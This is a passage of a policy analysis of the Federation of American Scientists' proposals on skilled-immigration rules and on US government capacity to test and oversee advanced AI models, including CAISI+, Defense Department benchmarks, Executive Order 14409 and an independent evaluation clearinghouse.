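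The 2024 Skills List was still in force in August 2026, according to the State Department's *Exchange Visitor Skills List* page. Revoking the order did not cancel the list, because the department had issued it separately under the 1970 law. The department published the list without asking for public comment, on the grounds that it concerned foreign affairs, and a later Secretary of State could quite easily restore China to it in the same way. The next scheduled review is in December 2027.

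Other changes have made the list less valuable. A Chinese researcher who no longer has to go home still needs another visa to stay, and in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, and in July a court refused to revive it. The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a fee of $103,265 through ordinary rule-making, Bureaucracy Times reported in *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). In September Trump extended the original order for another year, but the courts were still blocking the fee, as Anderson (2026) noted in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*.

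The government also issued a rule in July 2026 that sets a fixed period of stay for F and J visa holders, who could previously stay for as long as their programme lasted, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign students, journalists* (2026). When the administration first proposed the rule, with a four-year limit, Kraus noted that most PhDs take longer. In a survey he cited, 18% of international students who planned to finish a PhD and stay in the country said they would "definitely" not have come if such a rule had been in place.

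### The case for tighter rules

Supporters of the H-1B fee want to protect American workers. Trump argued in the proclamation imposing it that employers had used the visa to replace Americans with cheaper foreign staff. The same concern applies to Schedule A, since a longer list would let more employers skip the search for an American worker. Kraus replied that AI researchers often start companies and create jobs, and that firms may hire abroad if they cannot bring workers into the country. But he accepted that some Americans could lose jobs or earn less, and that policymakers face a trade-off between a larger AI industry and a larger native-born share of its jobs.

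Quaggin (2026) reported in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* that the administration defended its July 2026 rule as a way to combat visa fraud and strengthen national security. Kaushik also takes the risk of espionage seriously. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, given to the Senate energy committee in 2024 after he had left FAS, he warned that China's 2017 intelligence law can oblige even well-meaning researchers to help the state. He also found that researchers at Energy Department laboratories had worked with Chinese universities close to the military on at least 60 papers from 2024.

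His answer was to use "a scalpel" and "not a sledgehammer". He quoted a former counterintelligence chief, Bill Evanina, who had said that 99.9% of the roughly 350,000 Chinese students in the country were there legitimately, which would leave about 350 people to find. Evanina's figure was a rough estimate. It also does not fully answer Kaushik's own point about the intelligence law, because someone who arrives with no bad intentions could come under pressure later. Screening at the border would not catch that person, so much depends on security inside the laboratories.

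The oldest objection is that skilled emigration harms the home country. Congress created the Skills List so that poor countries would not lose the doctors, engineers and teachers they needed, and leading economists of the time agreed that losing skilled workers made those left behind poorer. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati recommended taxing skilled migrants to make up for the harm.

Clemens and colleagues argued that later research has mostly overturned this view. The chance to work abroad leads more people to train, and many of them never leave. One study found that in the Philippines, nine more nurses qualified for each one who moved to the United States. Migrants also send home about three times as much money as official foreign aid provides. This argument seems fairly strong for nurses but may apply less well to research scientists, who take much longer to train and are harder to replace.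 Kaushik and Sykes argued more narrowly, calling the principle behind the list "inherently valid" but objecting to applying it to a country as advanced as China.

### The Energy Department's AI plans

Kaushik also wrote about AI inside the government. In *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy's Role*, a statement for the Senate energy committee on September 20, 2023, he supported two plans already before the senators. The first was an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology in the Energy Department, which would assess American competitiveness and draw on the department's 17 national laboratories. The second was FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), a programme that would cost several billion dollars a year and use the department's supercomputers and scientific data to build AI models.

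Some of these models would train on classified data for work such as nuclear deterrence and biodefence. Kaushik wanted the department to build them, but warned that they could give adversaries "a single point of attack". Agencies usually limit the damage from a leak by dividing secrets among many systems and people. A model trained on all those secrets would bring them together, and anyone who stole it or gained access to it might be able to extract them. Kaushik said the systems had to be secure but did not propose a specific safeguard.

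The department opened the office in December 2023. In July 2024 senators introduced a bill to authorise FASST, but that Congress ended without passing it. In November 2025 Trump ordered the department to build a shared AI platform for science, called the Genesis Mission, which has much the same purpose as FASST. The plans for the office and FASST came from others, so Kaushik's statement is better evidence of what FAS supported than of its influence.

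By the time he testified in 2024, Kaushik was a senior fellow at American Policy Ventures. He again recommended classified models, but without the earlier warning about a single point of attack, and devoted more of his testimony to Chinese espionage and laboratory security. He also praised the AI Safety Institute, the new government body for testing AI models, for working with the Energy Department on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. When the new Skills List came out that December, he was a vice president at Beacon Global Strategies, a consulting firm. He told Bloomberg Government that China had used the old list as a loophole to acquire American knowledge.

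## Memos on the government's capacity to test and oversee AI, 2023 to 2026

The government needs reliable methods to test AI models, and much of the academic research on those methods depends on funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF). In September 2023 FAS published the study *Trust Issues*, which estimated how much of NSF's AI spending went to "trustworthy" AI, a figure NSF had not published. "Trustworthy" is a loose term for systems that are safe, reliable, explainable and fair.

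The study covered NSF's computer science directorate, the agency's main funder of AI research, from fiscal 2018 to 2022. A keyword search returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of them unrelated to AI. FAS drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and sorted the grants by main purpose. FAS counted work on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its output), robustness and safety, fairness, or privacy as trustworthy AI. The remaining AI grants were for making AI more capable or applying it in other fields.

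By this count, grants focused mainly on trustworthy AI received 10–15% of the AI funding in a typical year, or about 18% if grants with a partial focus are included. Robustness received around 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. NSF's dedicated programmes accounted for only about $20 million of the nearly $800 million a year, so most of the relevant work seems to have been funded through ordinary grants.

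FAS warned that the sorting relied on individual judgement and that an abstract can leave out some of a project's aims. The sample was also small. With 100 grants a year, a share of 12% has a margin of error of at least six percentage points, so FAS could easily have missed a modest trend. The one trend it reported, a rise in privacy research from under 1% to over 6% (0.1% to about 5% in the study's summary), could come from a few large grants. The rise also seems inconsistent with the finding that neither the total nor the other three categories had changed much.

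FAS recommended larger dedicated programmes and suggested that NSF ask every AI applicant how their project would contribute to trustworthy AI. FAS did not propose a target share.

### Fifteen memos for Congress

In June 2024 FAS published 15 memos from a sprint on AI legislation, three a day for a week. Six of the memos FAS lists were about education and four were about oversight: a hub for reporting AI incidents, an early warning office for AI-powered threats, a foundation to raise money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a legal safe harbour for AI researchers.

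A safe harbour protects people from punishment if they follow certain rules. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to try to make it do so, which often breaks the developer's terms of use. The developer could then close the researcher's account or sue. The memo proposed a safe harbour for good-faith research because without independent research nobody knows whether the systems already in use are safe.

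About a month later, NIST's AI Safety Institute included a voluntary version of the idea in draft guidance, recommending that developers provide "safe harbors for third-party safety research". In its public comment, FAS praised the recommendation and pointed to its own proposal. But NIST had probably written most of the draft before the memo appeared. Congress does not seem to have passed a law on the subject.

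### The AI safety fellowship

FAS then tried a longer programme, an AI safety fellowship run with the Aspen Institute from January to June 2025. It focused more on what happens after an author finishes writing. According to the call for applications, *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, fellows worked about five hours a week, or roughly 120 hours in total, for a $5,000 stipend. FAS had earlier estimated that a memo took 10 to 15 hours. It preferred applicants who were early in their careers and those who had already written a Day One proposal.

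Each fellow had a monthly meeting with an FAS mentor, two group calls a month, and training from Aspen in working with policymakers. Fellows had to complete at least three pieces of work to help get their idea adopted, and Aspen helped them plan this work. At the end they handed in a portfolio describing their difficulties, the relationships they had built, and the next opportunities. These portfolios would be strong evidence on why some memos succeed, but FAS does not appear to have published them.

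*Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduced the fellows' six memos on June 10. The four not discussed below covered AI in nuclear command systems, grants to state and local governments, interpretability, and research on AI assurance and security. The fellowship ended on June 30, which left fellows less than three weeks to promote the published memos, though they could have talked to officials while drafting them.

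FAS received more than 3,700 applications for the next round, in autumn 2026, according to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The new fellows' subjects include biosecurity, the AI safety workforce, and how the government evaluates models for its own use. Many people want to write AI policy, but officials may not have the time or money to act on their proposals. The 2025 memo on CAISI is a good example.

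### The proposal for CAISI+

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, by a 2025 fellow, proposed expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly NIST's AI Safety Institute, into a much larger "CAISI+". The author argued that the government could not independently assess the most serious risks. Recent tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for example, had not ruled out that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about a tenth of its British counterpart's, and NIST's offices were reportedly "crumbling".

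CAISI+, an office inside a standards agency, would test advanced models, fund research on controlling them, and warn the president in an emergency. By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put assessments into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees.

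The memo was much more cautious about giving CAISI+ power over companies. It recommended that the White House study whether CAISI+ might need subpoenas, an incident reporting system or a legal right to examine models, and report any gaps to Congress. In the meantime, CAISI+ would depend on voluntary agreements, so a developer could refuse to let it test a model even though its director could summon the National Security Council to discuss that model.

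The computing site would be fairly small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Security would be the hard part. Some tests require a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone who steals them can run the model. The core facility would therefore have no connection to outside networks and be able to withstand attacks by foreign states. Less sensitive tests could use the Energy Department's computers.

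Setting up CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million, and running it with 80 to 150 technical staff would cost $67 million to $155 million a year. The total over the five years of the proposed first authorisation would be $490 million to $1.05 billion. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would review the centre after three years. If Congress provided too little money, a NIST foundation like the one in the 2024 sprint might help, although private funding for a body that tests companies' products would raise questions about donors.

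The schedule was the weakest part of the plan. The author wanted full capacity by early 2027, but construction of the secure site would begin only 12 to 18 months into the programme. Even if the programme had started immediately, in June 2025, construction would have begun between June and December 2026, leaving at most about nine months to finish a facility that the author said would require new research to build.

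### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI gained some duties in July 2025, when the Trump administration released an AI Action Plan that gave it a part in managing national security risks. FAS welcomed this and said its own proposals could help, but warned that the plan would remain "aspirational" without money, staff and deadlines. The memo probably had little effect on the plan, which came out only six weeks later.

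Funding for the centre has lagged. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, reported that Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. In June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law, which would make it harder for an administration to abolish. The bill, which does not appear to have passed, would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number.

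The Institute for Progress, which had also worked on the Skills List, has recommended at least $84 million a year. This is near the lower end of the CAISI+ range and about what Britain spends:

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's actual funding, fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million |
| House bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| British counterpart | about $80 million |
| Institute for Progress | at least $84 million |
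| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |
| CAISI+ memo | $67–155 million, plus set-up |

In other ways CAISI was worse off in late 2026 than when the memo appeared. Burke (2026) reported in the Associated Press investigation *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that it had no permanent leader. In April the administration had hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Burke called the centre "tiny" and mentioned departures but gave no staff count. It still does some work through partners such as the company Scale AI, which released a test of dangerous chemistry knowledge in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

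The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump signed an order in September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Two former officials told Burke that the administration had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this could lead to findings being altered or muted to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages FAS's work on AI, told Burke she hoped nonpartisan experts would make policy.

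The CAISI+ memo had also proposed a direct line to the president, but combined it with a role defined in law, annual reports to Congress and outside reviews. These would make it harder to suppress a finding, and an informal arrangement has none of them.

### Benchmarks for the Defense Department

Another 2025 fellow wanted the Defense Department to test AI models before buying them. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The department had been developing some with Scale AI since February 2024, but had no general requirement to use them. The author proposed that its digital and AI office:

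- test models before awarding a contract, and keep testing them in use
- store the results in a shared repository
- have its own staff attack the models to find weaknesses
- measure how well people and models work together

The last item came from a programme to develop AI fighter pilots. Human test pilots could override the AI and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, a problem that testing the software alone would not have revealed.

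The author asked for another $10 million on top of an existing $10 million testing budget. This looks low, because the memo also says that benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions. (Its example is GPT-3, a model from 2020, presumably a slip for the much newer o3.)

It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the memo's proposals. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) notes that the AI Action Plan directed the department, CAISI and others to refine the department's framework for responsible AI and write an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. These instructions overlap with the memo's aims but do not require every model to pass a benchmark before purchase.

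### The partnership with the Future of Life Institute

FAS also spent 18 months working with the Future of Life Institute on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. The project ended in May 2026 with a report, *Converging Risks*. The report breaks each risk down into the threat, the vulnerability it exploits and the consequences. Its main argument is that AI makes these risks interact, while the government mostly handles them in separate agencies. Jedidah Isler, FAS's chief scientist, said the first step was to build government capacity and coordination.

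At the gala, FAS gave awards to Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, among others. Blackburn, like FAS, had opposed a ban on state AI laws, and she helped defeat it. Blumenthal had proposed a programme in the Energy Department to evaluate AI risks. FAS presumably also gave the awards to get to know legislators who might use its ideas. FAS did not say in its announcement how the partners shared the cost.

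### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in judging how well AI models can hack. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides which models score highly enough to be "covered frontier models". The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process for developers, according to IAPS, an AI policy think tank. Participating developers let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware (*Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

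The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, because the benchmark is classified. The process is also largely secret. The group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over it in September 2026, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

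Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed two changes for FAS in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu was mainly concerned that the NSA both helps write the benchmark and decides who meets it, with no outside check on mistakes. If the NSA sets the benchmark wrongly, a harmless model could be delayed or a dangerous one could escape scrutiny. Developers also have little reason to volunteer for a test they cannot see.

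Liu wanted federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to do the testing. Universities or nonprofits run these centres, which already have secure sites and cleared staff. The centres would report whether a model exceeds each threshold, and the NSA's director would still decide. The government checks the security of cloud services in a similar way. Liu estimated that the testing would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, starting with 15 to 30 evaluations a year.

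The other change was for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, covering their role in critical infrastructure, their security, the public benefit and their record-keeping. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and without criteria it could go to well-connected companies. Liu cited a 2021 federal cyber defence partnership that never published clear membership rules and drew its first members largely from the biggest vendors.

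Liu's memo came out on October 9, more than two months after the order's deadline for the voluntary process. She wanted the criteria in place before the first assessments, so the memo was late by the standard of FAS's advice on policy windows.

The research centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which funds them and includes the NSA. Liu accepted that they are "not perfectly insulated" but thought them better than having the NSA check its own work. Another FAS author had wanted to make CAISI the centre of federal testing in 2025, but by late 2026 Liu had rejected it as the tester, partly because its budget was too small to complete enough evaluations within 30 days.

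### An evaluation clearinghouse

Eleven days before Liu's memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a different approach in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). AI companies currently test their own models or choose the firm that does. An evaluator who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, so Garcia and Siegel Singh wanted a federal clearinghouse, funded by fees from developers who opted in, to accredit evaluators and assign them to companies. They asked Congress to act because recent Supreme Court decisions had made it harder for federal agencies to work independently of the president.

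Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a competitive market of licensed verifiers. Competition might produce better tests, but it could also reward the most lenient verifier if companies can choose who verifies them.

The day after the clearinghouse memo appeared, the White House announced a voluntary safety accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Her company, however, sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules.

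### Objections to larger testing powers

Some critics welcome testing but do not want to give the executive branch so much discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called Executive Order 14409 a step in the right direction but warned that its vague criteria could let an administration punish companies it disliked, according to *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Liu's published criteria would partly solve this, because a company that lost out could cite them. The threshold for covered models would stay secret, though the NSA's director would at least have to decide with an outside assessment on file.

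Another worry is that voluntary tests will become compulsory. The law firm Skadden noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that some commentators see the order as a step towards stricter regulation. The FAS memos mostly avoid this objection by keeping participation voluntary, but that leaves them open to the opposite criticism. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory vetting before release. Sexton has a point, because a developer with an alarming model has the least reason to submit it. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, but manufacturers of those products cannot opt out of safety rules.

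The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how to test AI well enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, results often come without error margins, and a certificate may be outdated once the developer changes the system. The CAISI+ author replied that even people who doubt particular risks often support better evaluations. That is a good reason to fund research, but a weaker reason to let a test result trigger an emergency meeting of the National Security Council.

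The Council also thinks skilled testers will be the scarcest resource, since so many work for AI companies. The CAISI+ memo recommended special hiring rules and higher pay to attract them. The House bill would instead cap the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment too.
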